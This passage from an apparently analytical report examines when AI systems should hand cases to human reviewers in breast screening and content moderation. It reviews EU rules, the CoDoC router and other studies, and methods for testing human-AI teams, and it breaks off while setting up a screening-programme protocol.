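The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs moderation more directly. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People can complain if a platform removes their post or leaves up one they reported. Complaints about posts left up partly offset the bias of appeals towards wrongful removals.

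The rule requires a handover at the complaint stage but leaves the first decision to the platform. It is also vague about what staff must do. A moderator who approves 300 AI recommendations an hour spends 12 seconds on each, and the wording does not make clear whether that counts as supervision. Article 12, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, separately gives users a way to contact the platform that does not rely only on automated tools. Meta employees have described users who could not reach anyone, which is a practical problem and may also breach this article.

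Article 15 of the DSA requires yearly reports on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which could help outsiders check whether a model does worse in, say, Dutch than in English. A handover rule also requires a comparison between the model's error rate and reviewers' error rates on the same posts, but the DSA does not require platforms to publish the reviewers' rates.

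### Who holds the data, and who gains

A vendor of diagnostic software controls the model, while the hospital holds its readers' decisions and the later biopsy results, so neither can train a router alone. A contract could let them combine what they have, since two-stage training needs only the software's scores from the vendor. But the vendor would have to rescore old scans and share the results after every update, and the readers would have to accept the use of their error records.

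The amended AI Act lets vendors and hospitals use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but bars them from passing data used on this basis to anyone else. A hospital that found its router failing one ethnic group could not send the vendor the underlying records under that provision.

Evidence about motives is uneven. Screening researchers openly aim to save reading time. Press reports cite expected savings at Meta, which denies that cost was its motive. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) also mentions savings, but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no independent evidence. Vendors may plausibly prefer to sell aids, and hospitals may plausibly avoid routers for fear of liability, but neither motive is documented.

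Training would not remove these incentives, because someone still has to choose the penalty for each human review. A platform that mainly wanted to cut costs could set a high penalty, send very few posts to reviewers and still truthfully describe its system as optimised.

### The case for fixed rules

A hospital can state a threshold in one sentence, and an auditor can apply it to any past case and get the same answer. Its failures are also fairly easy to trace. If the share of scans above the cut-off jumps from 7% to 10% overnight, the likely cause is a software update. A jump in a router's deferral rate is harder to explain, because it could come from the software, the mix of patients, or a new estimate of a reviewer's accuracy.

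Fixed rules also treat similar cases the same way. Suppose two women have near-identical scans, of a kind the AI reads correctly 85% of the time. A router might send the first scan to a radiologist with an estimated accuracy of 92%, but leave the second to the AI because the radiologist on duty that day has an estimated accuracy of 80%. Each choice gives the woman the better chance of a correct reading, but the hospital would have trouble explaining to the second woman why no doctor looked at her scan.

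Human review can have value even where it does not raise accuracy. Patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted accountability to stay clear, the commission's chairs report in the foreword to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. A user who complains about a platform's moderation decision can explain that she quoted a threat to condemn it, which the classifier may not have been able to tell. A reviewer with enough time and authority can then reverse the decision.

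These arguments support rules that people can inspect, but these do not have to be thresholds on the AI's score. A platform could test reviewers and the AI on the same posts once a year, then publish a short list of the languages and topics that go to people. A hospital could do the same for types of scan. Such a rule would stay fixed between revisions and would not track individual reviewers, which might also keep it outside the AI Act's provisions on managing workers. It would be somewhat less accurate than a router that judges each case separately, and tests can measure the difference.

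## What tests of trained handover have found

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is an early router that its makers tested on real clinicians' past decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in July 2023. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and Google paid for the study. CoDoC is an add-on for a diagnostic AI that the hospital cannot modify, so it uses two-stage training.

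### How CoDoC learns which scores to trust

For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the ground truth. It never uses the image. It keeps the AI's normal cut-off for calling a case positive and calculates, for every score, whether handing over cases with that score would have improved the results.

Above that cut-off the AI would recall every woman, so a handover changes the outcome only for women whom the reader would clear. Clearing a woman is a gain if she is healthy and a loss if she has cancer. Handing over the cases with score z is therefore worthwhile when

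(1 − λ) · h(z) > λ · s(z)

where h(z) is the share of all healthy women who have that score and whom the reader would clear, s(z) is the same share among women with cancer, and λ is the weight on sensitivity as against specificity. Below the cut-off the calculation is reversed, because a handover there matters only for women whom the reader would recall.

Suppose that, in one band of scores just above the cut-off, handing cases to the reader would clear 3% of all healthy women and 1% of all women with cancer. Specificity would rise by three percentage points and sensitivity would fall by one. If λ is 0.5, the reader should get these cases. If λ is 0.8, the AI should keep them, because the weighted loss (0.8) exceeds the weighted gain (0.6).

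An older method, threshold search, tries different cut-offs on past cases and keeps those with the best combined result. When the past cases include few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs do equally well and there is no good way to choose between them. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing the data, spreading each past case over neighbouring scores so that the estimated gain changes gradually and crosses zero at definite points.

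This usually gives two cut-offs, with the AI deciding cases with very low or very high scores and the clinician deciding the rest. CoDoC is a pair of confidence thresholds whose positions depend on clinicians' past performance.

### CoDoC in breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Cancer was confirmed in 414 of them within 39 months, so the ground truth included many cancers that the original readers had missed.

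| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, handing over to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, handing over to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

In the headline result, CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, with the same number of missed cancers and 66% less work. The workload figure matches the last row of the table, but the table's specificities imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women. CoDoC also found slightly more cancers at that setting, so the 25% probably refers to a setting where sensitivity was exactly equal.

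Dvijotham and colleagues make another claim that their figures don't fully support. They write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's time. At that setting, its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test counted a drop of up to five points as "non-inferior", which is a generous margin for a screening programme. The comparison with the first reader alone is more impressive, because CoDoC did better on both measures with about a seventh of the reading.

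CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader in the English test, including those whose decisions it had not learned from. One pair of cut-offs can evidently help a whole team even if it ignores differences between readers.

The researchers also tested the AI at an American screening centre, where it performed worse, and chose new cut-offs from local records. CoDoC could then raise sensitivity from the local reader's 50.0% to 56.9%, or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, with roughly half the readings. In a third test, at New York University, CoDoC worked with a different AI and raised specificity from the reader's 84.5% to 90.9%. Sensitivity was 96.7% for both CoDoC and the reader, but the test set had only about 30 cancers. The New York data also counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days, which probably explains much of the gap in sensitivity between the New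 York reader (96.7%) and the English first reader (62.7%).

All these results come from old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) called the work "purely theoretical" and said none of it had been done in a real clinical setting, though the team was working with partners on further evaluation. The calculation assumes that readers would have made the same decisions if they had seen only the cases CoDoC gave them. That is doubtful, because there is evidence that people decide differently depending on the mix of cases they see.

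### When the AI's score can't help

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had read the X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory sputum test, whose result served as the ground truth.

For three of the AI systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone at similar sensitivity, which cut false positives by 5–15%. It sent roughly one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist. For the other two systems, which were the most accurate, it did not significantly improve results.

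To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for handover. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule based only on the AI's score could have done much better. A hospital can run this check on its own records before it pays for a handover system. A router that also used the X-ray or the patient's history, which CoDoC did not, might still have found cases where the radiologists were better.

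### A three-way router for chest X-rays

In an Oxford preprint released in September 2026, Sun and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their router could assign a finding to the AI, an unassisted radiologist or an AI-assisted one. They tested it on Collab-CXR's 324 X-rays and pooled readings.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unassisted radiologist | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| AI-assisted radiologist | 92.3% |
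| Best two-way router (AI or unassisted radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Best three-way router | 97.5% |

The three-way router handed over 38.2% of cases and made about a third as many errors as the AI-assisted radiologist. If this result holds up, it is a far bigger improvement than CoDoC's.

However, one version of the router reached 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture". Without the X-ray or the AI's output, it had to follow one fixed rule for each of the 14 findings. Adding the image lowered its accuracy to 94.4%.

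The accuracy of a list like this can't exceed the average, across findings, of the best decision maker's accuracy on each one. With two decision makers, that limit is the average of their overall accuracies plus half the average gap between them on a single finding. Suppose the AI is right on 96% of fractures and 88% of enlarged hearts, and the reverse is true of the radiologist. Both average 92% and the gap is 8 points on each finding, so the list scores 92% plus 4 points, or 96%.

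Sun and colleagues' best two-way router, which was given the name of the finding, scored 92.0%. If no such router could score higher, the AI and the unassisted radiologists would have to be almost equally accurate on every finding, with a typical gap of 0.1 points. But the preprint describes clear differences, with the AI furthest ahead on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures. The two-way router must therefore have missed gains that a simple list assigning each finding to the more accurate reader would have captured. Sun and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, or learned chance patterns in a small dataset. It is strange that this would happen with two options when the three-way router learned to choose among three from the same X-rays.

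If the two-way result is right, the 97.5% is harder to believe. On a typical finding, the AI-assisted radiologists would have to be about 11 points better or worse than the stronger of the other two, with the gains and losses almost cancelling out across findings. But these radiologists gave the AI's predictions little weight.

The preprint doesn't report how accurate a fixed list would be, though that is the most important comparison. If the 97.5% figure is correct, a hospital could use the list instead of a router. The figure is not evidence that a router can identify the particular X-rays that need a person.

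The routers were also trained with different losses. The best one used a simple loss that trains a network to predict whether each decision maker will be right. Routers trained with a formal surrogate loss designed for learning to defer reached 94.4% at most, and about 92% when the image was also an input. A proof of consistency applies to unlimited data, so it guarantees little with 324 X-rays. Some versions received the radiologist's own answer as an input, which would not be available in practice before the router decides whether to defer to her, but this did not raise the best score.

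Sun and colleagues found the same ordering on two larger collections, where the three-way router reached 98.8% and 96.9%. The unassisted readings are real, but the AI and the assisted radiologists were simulated, with error rates that depended on the finding, a pattern a router can easily exploit. CoDoC's tests on thousands of mammograms are further evidence against the preprint's claim to be the first test on real readings.

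### A smaller gain on the same X-rays

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same three options on Collab-CXR and found a much smaller gain. The system it tested is meant to adapt without retraining when the charge for a review changes. It learns to predict each option's result for a given case. When someone sets a charge, it picks the option with the lowest expected total of error and charge.

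They prove that if the predicted losses are within ε of the true ones for all the rules and charges considered, the system's loss is at most 2ε above that of the best rule in a chosen set, plus a small term for randomness in its choices. They also give a training procedure that repeatedly searches for a rule and a charge for which the predicted loss is wrong, then corrects the prediction. For the X-rays, they used an ordinary neural network instead.

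The researchers trained the network on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65, for the same two broad findings as in Agarwal and colleagues' main results (lung patches and heart abnormalities). Each answer scored 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth, so a probability of 0.7 for a finding that was present scored 0.7. They compared the network with using the single option that had done best in training for every case.

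With no charge for reviews, the router scored about 0.025 more than that single option. Much of this came from treating the two findings differently. The single option was the AI-assisted radiologist, who scored 0.743 on heart abnormalities, while the AI alone scored 0.768, exactly the same as the router. The published figures therefore allow a comparison that Gao and colleagues did not make, with a list that gives heart abnormalities to the AI and lung patches to whichever of the two is better at that charge:

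| Charge per review | One option for everything | One option per finding | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.782 |
| 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| 0.05 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

The scores are averages over the two findings, after subtracting the charge. The list achieves about half of the router's gain when there is no charge for reviews, and most of it at a charge of 0.02. At 0.05, the list does slightly better than the router. The comparison slightly favours the list because the list uses results from the test cases. With 65 X-rays, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

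The scoring also rewards overstating certainty. A radiologist who believes that a finding has a 30% probability can expect a score of 0.58 if she reports 30% and 0.70 if she reports zero. Some of the differences between the AI and the radiologists may therefore reflect how extreme their stated probabilities are.

### Choosing among twelve eye doctors

In *MPD2-Router*, Zhan (2026) trained a router for diagnosing glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The router sends each image to an AI or to one or more of up to 12 human readers, based on the AI's output, the quality of the photograph and measurements of the optic nerve. On 899 test images from three collections, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the AI alone to 96.0% with the router, which handed over 43.7% of the images. Five other trained routers scored between 92.5% and 94.9%.

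The AI is a weak baseline. Only 133 of the 899 images showed glaucoma, so calling every eye healthy would have been right 85.2% of the time. The AI had been trained on one collection of images and raised far too many false alarms on the other two. Adjusting its cut-off might have prevented some of them without a human reader.

Most of the readers' decisions were also artificial. Only the Chákṣu collection, from India, has real diagnoses, made by five ophthalmologists. For the Chinese collection, Zhan generated diagnoses from experts' outlines of the optic nerve, then required a minimum number of the simulated readers to be right on each image. For the Singaporean collection, Zhan copied diagnoses from similar-looking images that had the same correct diagnosis.

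On the 336 Chákṣu test images, the router was right on 95.8% and handed over 49.1%. An older trained router was right on 94.9%, or three fewer images, and handed over 47.0%. The older router had the lower total cost once reader time was included.

According to the published figures, the AI had called 133 of these images glaucoma and 203 healthy. The new router sent all 133 suspected cases to an ophthalmologist, along with 32 of the others, and left 171 to the AI, which had missed glaucoma in 3 of them. A single cut-off on the AI's score would also let the AI clear low-risk images and have people check the rest. Zhan didn't test such a cut-off, so how much the training added is unknown.

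A cut-off doesn't determine which ophthalmologist reads a doubtful image, though, and the five differed a great deal. On the images available for each, some of which had copied diagnoses, one had a sensitivity of 92% and another 46%. The second had the higher specificity, so part of the difference is in how readily they diagnose glaucoma. The first was still the most accurate of the five at 94.7%, and a clinic that knew this could send her the doubtful images. Routing by case would improve on this only if her colleagues were better than her on some recognisable kind of image.

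### Tests on moderation data

The evidence for content moderation is thinner. Mou and colleagues tested their router on hate-speech tweets but used invented figures for the reviewers' accuracy. Lykouris and Weng simulated both the posts and the reviewers.

Gao and colleagues included a task somewhat closer to moderation, detecting sarcasm in text. They simulated people's responses with a model fitted to real interactions between people and AI advice. With no penalty for reviews, the AI alone was right 77.6% of the time, and the best fixed rule from a set that included simple handover rules was right 79.2% of the time. Their trained system scored 80.6% in one version and 78.5% in another. The better version consulted a person on only 9.9% of cases, but this counts only consultations after the person's first judgement, which the system needed on every case. A platform therefore could not use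 it to avoid having people read posts.

Real people did take part in the fact-checking experiment, whose best policy used two cut-offs set from participants' measured accuracy, much as CoDoC does.

### Trained routers against well-set thresholds

The evidence suggests that a threshold chosen using reviewers' past decisions already captures most of the gain from training a handover rule. These results could also mean that hospitals and platforms are missing a large gain by not training their rules, but the evidence for that is weaker.

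In the most direct comparison, from CoDoC's own tests, CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the large English and Bangladeshi datasets. CoDoC was better only on the New York data, where few cancers were available for setting the cut-offs. Both methods learn from clinicians' records, so the comparison doesn't justify a cut-off chosen to meet a workload target, such as MASAI's riskiest tenth. It suggests that simple cut-offs use the score well once a hospital has the records.

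Studies have not yet shown that routers that see more than the score work better with real readers. In both studies of Collab-CXR, much or all of the gain could have come from a fixed list of findings. In the glaucoma study, on the images with real diagnoses, the router behaved much like a cut-off. None of these medical studies compares a router that sees the image with cut-offs tuned on reviewers' records at the same deferral rate. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads medical reports and the least confident cases are handed over, but does not compare it with a trained router.

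More elaborate routers may still prove worthwhile, because a trained rule can do better where reviewers' accuracy is uneven, as in Madras and colleagues' simulations. Collab-CXR is poorly suited to detecting this effect because it is small and its readings are pooled. The two strongest tuberculosis systems would be better for testing it, since their scores alone are known to be useless for deciding which cases to hand over.

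Tuning the cut-offs takes relatively little data and computing power. Dvijotham and Cemgil designed CoDoC to run on a single computer and learn from a few hundred examples, without access to the images. Screening would require more examples, because cancers are rare. A router that reads the images would need even more data, and to justify the extra effort it would have to beat the tuned cut-offs, which is harder than beating the ones in use now.

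## How to test whether a person and an AI do better together

To show that a handover rule is worth training, a hospital or platform has to compare the trained rule with the simpler arrangements it could use instead. The test should include at least four of these and score them all on the same kinds of case against the same ground truth.

| Alternative to the trained rule | What the comparison shows |
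|---|---|
| AI alone | Whether people add anything |
| Reviewer alone | Whether the AI adds anything |
| AI-assisted reviewer on every case | Whether dividing the cases beats showing the AI's output |
| Tuned confidence threshold, at the same deferral rate | Whether the router has learned anything beyond the AI's score |

A fixed list that gives each kind of case to whoever is better at it would be a useful extra comparison, since such a list could have produced much of the gain in both studies of Collab-CXR. A tuned threshold can also achieve complementarity, so complementarity alone doesn't show that the training was needed.

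### Beating the unaided reviewer

Suppose a reviewer is right on 70% of cases without the AI and 82% with it, while the AI alone is right on 90%. A trial that doesn't test the AI alone would show the 12-point improvement, but not that the hospital would gain another 8 points by letting the AI decide alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI in 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone.

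The same three researchers had published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement gives both some support. However, results vary enormously between experiments, so neither average can predict how a particular screening programme will perform. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

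Some of the deficit may also arise because testers pick the better performer after seeing the scores. If the AI and the reviewer each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 cases, the higher of the two scores will average about 82%. A combined system with a true accuracy of 81% would then look worse than the better performer, even though it is more accurate than either. Testers can avoid this by using one set of cases to pick the better performer and another to compare it with the combined system.

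The 2024 analysis found that combining people and AI worked better where people were the stronger side, whereas the update found that AI helped people most where the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a strong AI can help a reviewer a great deal and still do better without her, as in the example above. The update also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is the closest either analysis comes to evidence for handover, but the finding is exploratory and concerns dividing up a task, whereas handover divides up cases.

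Feedback may also affect how well a person and an AI do together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier meta-analysis and found tentatively better results in experiments that told people whether they had been right. When people got this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with a gain over whichever of the two did better alone. Without it, explanations were associated with a loss. A trial should therefore give reviewers only the feedback they will get at work. Telling radiologists the right answer after every scan would make a screening system look better than it is, because in practice the answer can take years to arrive.

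*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains why the best arrangement can change as AI improves. In its model, AI assistance helps a reviewer only if what the AI adds to her knowledge outweighs the harm from her misusing it. The model assumes that she double-counts evidence she shares with the AI. If most of the AI's information duplicates hers, assistance is never the best choice, and a hospital should go straight from the reviewer alone to the AI alone once the AI is good enough. With less overlap, the assisted reviewer does best for a time, but the AI alone eventually overtakes her unless she gets better at using it. A test result may therefore no longer hold when the AI changes, and all the arrangements need to be tested again.

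### How much room there is for improvement

A hospital that has both the AI's and a reviewer's answers for the same cases can calculate the highest accuracy any router could achieve, which is the share of cases that at least one of them got right. If each is wrong on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of cases, so the maximum accuracy is 99.36%. The maximum is lower when their errors overlap more.

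| Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer also makes | Both wrong | Highest possible accuracy | Possible gain over either alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (independent errors) | 0.64% | 99.36% | 7.36 points |
| 25% | 2% | 98% | 6 points |
| 50% | 4% | 96% | 4 points |
| 100% | 8% | 92% | None |

For yes-or-no decisions, a hospital can get a rougher limit on the gain without any ground truth. A router can improve on the AI only where the reviewer disagrees with it, so if they disagree on 3% of scans, accuracy can't rise by more than three percentage points.

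No real router reaches the ceiling, because that would require knowing in advance who will be right. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of a group of cases and the reviewer on 70%, with independent errors. At least one of them is right on 88% of the cases. But if the router has no information that distinguishes these cases from one another, the best it can do is send them all to the reviewer, which gets 70% right, 18 points below the ceiling.

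Training a router to predict hindsight labels doesn't solve this. In the same group, the AI is wrong and the reviewer right on 28% of cases. If the designer marks only those cases for handover, the router learns that handover is usually unnecessary and leaves the whole group to the AI, which is right 60% of the time. Marking every case the reviewer got right would work here, but the router would then also hand over a group where she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that no fixed way of labelling the four possible outcomes gives the best rule in every situation, so the router has to estimate and compare the two accuracies.

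### Accuracy at each deferral rate

A router usually scores each case by how much a reviewer would help, and the designer chooses the cut-off. Plotting accuracy against deferral rate across all cut-offs gives a curve. The invented figures below illustrate three such curves.

| Deferral rate | Random choice of cases | Tuned threshold | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AI alone) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
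| 10% | 89.8% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| 100% (reviewer alone) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

At a deferral rate of 20%, the trained rule is one point more accurate than the threshold. Comparing the trained rule at 20% with the threshold at 10% would give a gain of 1.5 points, but part of that would come from the extra human work. The table also shows that the trained rule at 10% is more accurate than the threshold at 40%. A short-staffed hospital might care more about the staff time this saves than about the extra point.

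Dividing the gain over the AI by the deferral rate gives the reviewers' advantage on the cases they receive. For the trained rule at 10%, that is 1.8 / 0.1, or 18 points. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, calculated this advantage for seven handover methods on existing datasets. When the most accurate method handed over 10% of the tweets in a hate-speech dataset, people were about 30 points more accurate than the model on those tweets, so the whole system gained about three points. On chest X-rays, the advantage peaked at 21 points, at a deferral rate of 20%. On galaxy images, they found no significant gain at any deferral rate.

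An overall curve can hide differences between groups of patients. Palomba and colleagues found a significant benefit from handover for men's X-rays and a smaller, non-significant one for women's, and concluded that the system helped men but not women. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the benefit differs between them. A test should estimate that difference directly.

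When misses and false alarms differ in seriousness, the vertical axis should show a weighted total of errors instead of accuracy. Suppose that, among 10,000 women, rule A misses 12 cancers and raises 300 false alarms, while rule B misses 9 and raises 360. Rule A makes fewer errors, 312 against 369. But rule B finds three more cancers with 60 more false alarms, so B is better if a missed cancer is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The programme should choose that weight before it sees the results, and publish the raw counts for anyone who would choose a different one. It can add a weight for reviewer time in the same way.

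### Why old decisions are not enough

The easiest test is to apply the router to reviewers' past decisions and assume that the reviewers would decide the same way in the new system. CoDoC's developers used this test.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), whose authors include two of CoDoC's developers, tested this assumption with people looking for animals in wildlife photographs. Participants were more accurate when told that the AI had passed a photograph on to them, but less accurate when shown the AI's prediction. The researchers doubted that the same pattern would hold for other tasks, but they concluded that one can't reliably predict how a combined system will perform from old human labels.

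The order of the cases may matter as well as the mix. In their galaxy experiment, Pesenti and colleagues found signs that people who saw mostly one type of picture were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. A test should therefore give reviewers the sequence of cases that the rule would produce, with the same information on the screen. Old decisions are still useful for tuning cut-offs and for calculating the ceiling, which may show that a trial isn't worth running.

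### Randomising what the reviewer sees

A randomised trial can compare error rates even when the true outcome is missing for cases that nobody checked. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues developed the method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) for bail hearings in Wisconsin, where a judge who demands cash bail never finds out how the defendant would have behaved without it.

In screening, the errors are false alarms plus missed cancers, and the missed cancers are all the cancers minus those found. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, so the unknown total cancels out:

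difference in errors = difference in false alarms − difference in cancers found

MASAI's AI group had 7 more false alarms but found 76 more cancers, so it made 69 fewer errors overall. This calculation counts any overdiagnosed cancer as a success.

In the bail trial, a judge saw a risk score's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Seeing it made her agree with the score somewhat more often but didn't change her error rate. The score never decided a case alone, so the method can give only a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the researchers concluded that it would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required bail too often.

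### Using the cut-off as an experiment

Palomba and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a handover rule is already in use. A platform can usually run its model on the posts that went to people and compare the two sets of answers directly. A hospital that lets an AI decide some scans has no human answer for those, but the rule's cut-off creates a natural experiment. If the cut-off is 0.2, scans that score 0.199 and 0.201 are almost alike, but the AI decides one and a person decides the other. A jump in accuracy at the cut-off then measures the effect of changing the decision maker. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

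The jump is also the slope of the curve of accuracy against deferral rate, so the hospital can use it to decide which way to move the cut-off. If reviewers are more accurate than the AI on cases right at the cut-off, the hospital should hand over more cases. The jump is zero at the most accurate cut-off.

The comparison works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off. MASAI's radiologists could see when a scan scored 10, so a jump there might come from closer attention as well as from the second reader. The comparison also measures the effect only near the cut-off, and it needs a lot of data. On real datasets, most of the jumps that Palomba and colleagues estimated were not statistically significant.

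Platforms have enough data to compare posts that score just above and just below a cut-off. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, started with 412 million Facebook comments and compared those scoring within five percentage points of the cut-offs for hiding and deleting. A randomised trial would have meant deliberately leaving harmful comments up, which bad actors could have exploited. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment led to fewer later violations, even by other people, while hiding one had little effect. The study measured users' later behaviour, not the accuracy of decisions, but a platform could make the same comparison at the cut-off that sends posts to human reviewers.

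Where randomising is acceptable, a programme can learn more by tossing a coin for cases in a band around the cut-off. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much more. If the band contains a share Δ of all cases, the data are worth

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as much as a pure cut-off comparison of the same size. Randomising the middle 20% of cases adds about 24%, randomising half of them makes the data worth 2.3 times as much, and randomising all of them makes the data worth four times as much. The formula assumes straight-line relationships, evenly spread scores and a cut-off that splits the cases in half.

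Near a well-chosen cut-off, the AI and the reviewer are about equally accurate, so assigning cases at random there does little harm. But most handover rules send far fewer than half of cases to people, and *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that randomising only within a central band is then a poor choice. The design needs only two probabilities of review, one for cases below a certain score and another for those above it. If the lower probability isn't zero, reviewers also audit some of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone.

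### Reviewers who get used to the AI

A reviewer may work with an AI quite differently in her tenth month than on her first day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first getting the AI from the further change that comes with use. The sum of the two is the effect of using the AI all along. If assistance does harm at first but helps later, reviewers probably need training before they start. If it helps at first and the benefit then fades, they may be relying on it too much or ignoring its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi also compare how well people work after the AI is taken away with how well people work who never had it, which would reveal a loss of skill.

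In one proposed trial, some reviewers always have the AI and some never do. A third group starts using it at different times, and a fourth stops using it at different times.

The more common practice, randomising case by case, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. Seeing its advice makes people 5 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first, and 25 points more likely after long use, whether or not it is right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, showing the advice on every case eventually raises accuracy by 20 points, because the AI is usually right. In a trial that shows the advice on a random half of cases, people get only half as used to it, so the estimated gain is 12 points.

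Some screening trials have a similar weakness. MASAI's 16 radiologists read for both groups, and centres in the EDITH trial switch between arrangements by clinic day. If working with AI made radiologists worse at reading without it, the control group's results would suffer and the trial would overstate the benefit of AI.

The staggered trial needs many reviewers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it gave more accurate estimates than case-by-case randomising only with at least about 175 reviewers when past use had a strong effect, and nearly 3,700 when the effect was weak. A smaller programme would do better to assign each reviewer, or each centre, to one arrangement for the whole trial. That measures the overall effect efficiently, but it can't separate the AI's immediate effect from the effect of past use.

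### Comparing two rules where they disagree

Suppose a new handover rule and an old one choose the same decision maker for 95% of cases. Unless one rule changes how reviewers behave, any difference in results must come from the other 5%. If the AI and the reviewer give different answers in one fifth of those remaining cases, and the new rule's choice is right in 60% of these disagreements, the new rule is 0.2 percentage points more accurate overall.

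If each rule were tested on its own group of cases, and both were right about 92% of the time, a trial would need about 285,000 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A test that collects both answers on the disputed cases needs only about 194 cases where the answers clash. To find them, reviewers would have to judge about 970 disputed cases, out of 19,400 cases in total. If the question has only two possible answers, experts need to rule only on the 194 clashes.

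Unknown outcomes also cancel out when two rules make the same decisions on the cases concerned, as *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows. Suppose both rules let the AI clear the same 9,000 scans, which nobody checks and which may hide up to 100 cancers. Among the other scans, rule A missed 10 cancers and rule B missed 14. A therefore missed exactly four fewer in total, because any hidden cancers are the same ones for both rules. Calculating a separate range for each rule loses this information. A's total would be between 10 and 110 and B's between 14 and 114, so subtracting one range from the other would give anything from 104 fewer missed cancers for A to 96 more.

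Rare outcomes require much larger samples, which is partly why MASAI's confidence interval for interval cancers was so wide. To compare sensitivity with the same rate of disputed scans and the same 60% success rate, a programme would need 970 cancers among the disputed scans. At six cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 160,000 disputed scans from 3.2 million women. If the disputed scans all came from a high-risk group like MASAI's score of 10, where 7% had cancer, about 280,000 women would be enough.

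### A protocol for a screening programme

Suppose a programme screens 200,000 women a year. At least one radiologist reads every scan, and the 7% with the highest AI scores get a second reading. Its managers want to know whether a trained rule for choosing which scans get one would make better use of those 14,000 second readings.

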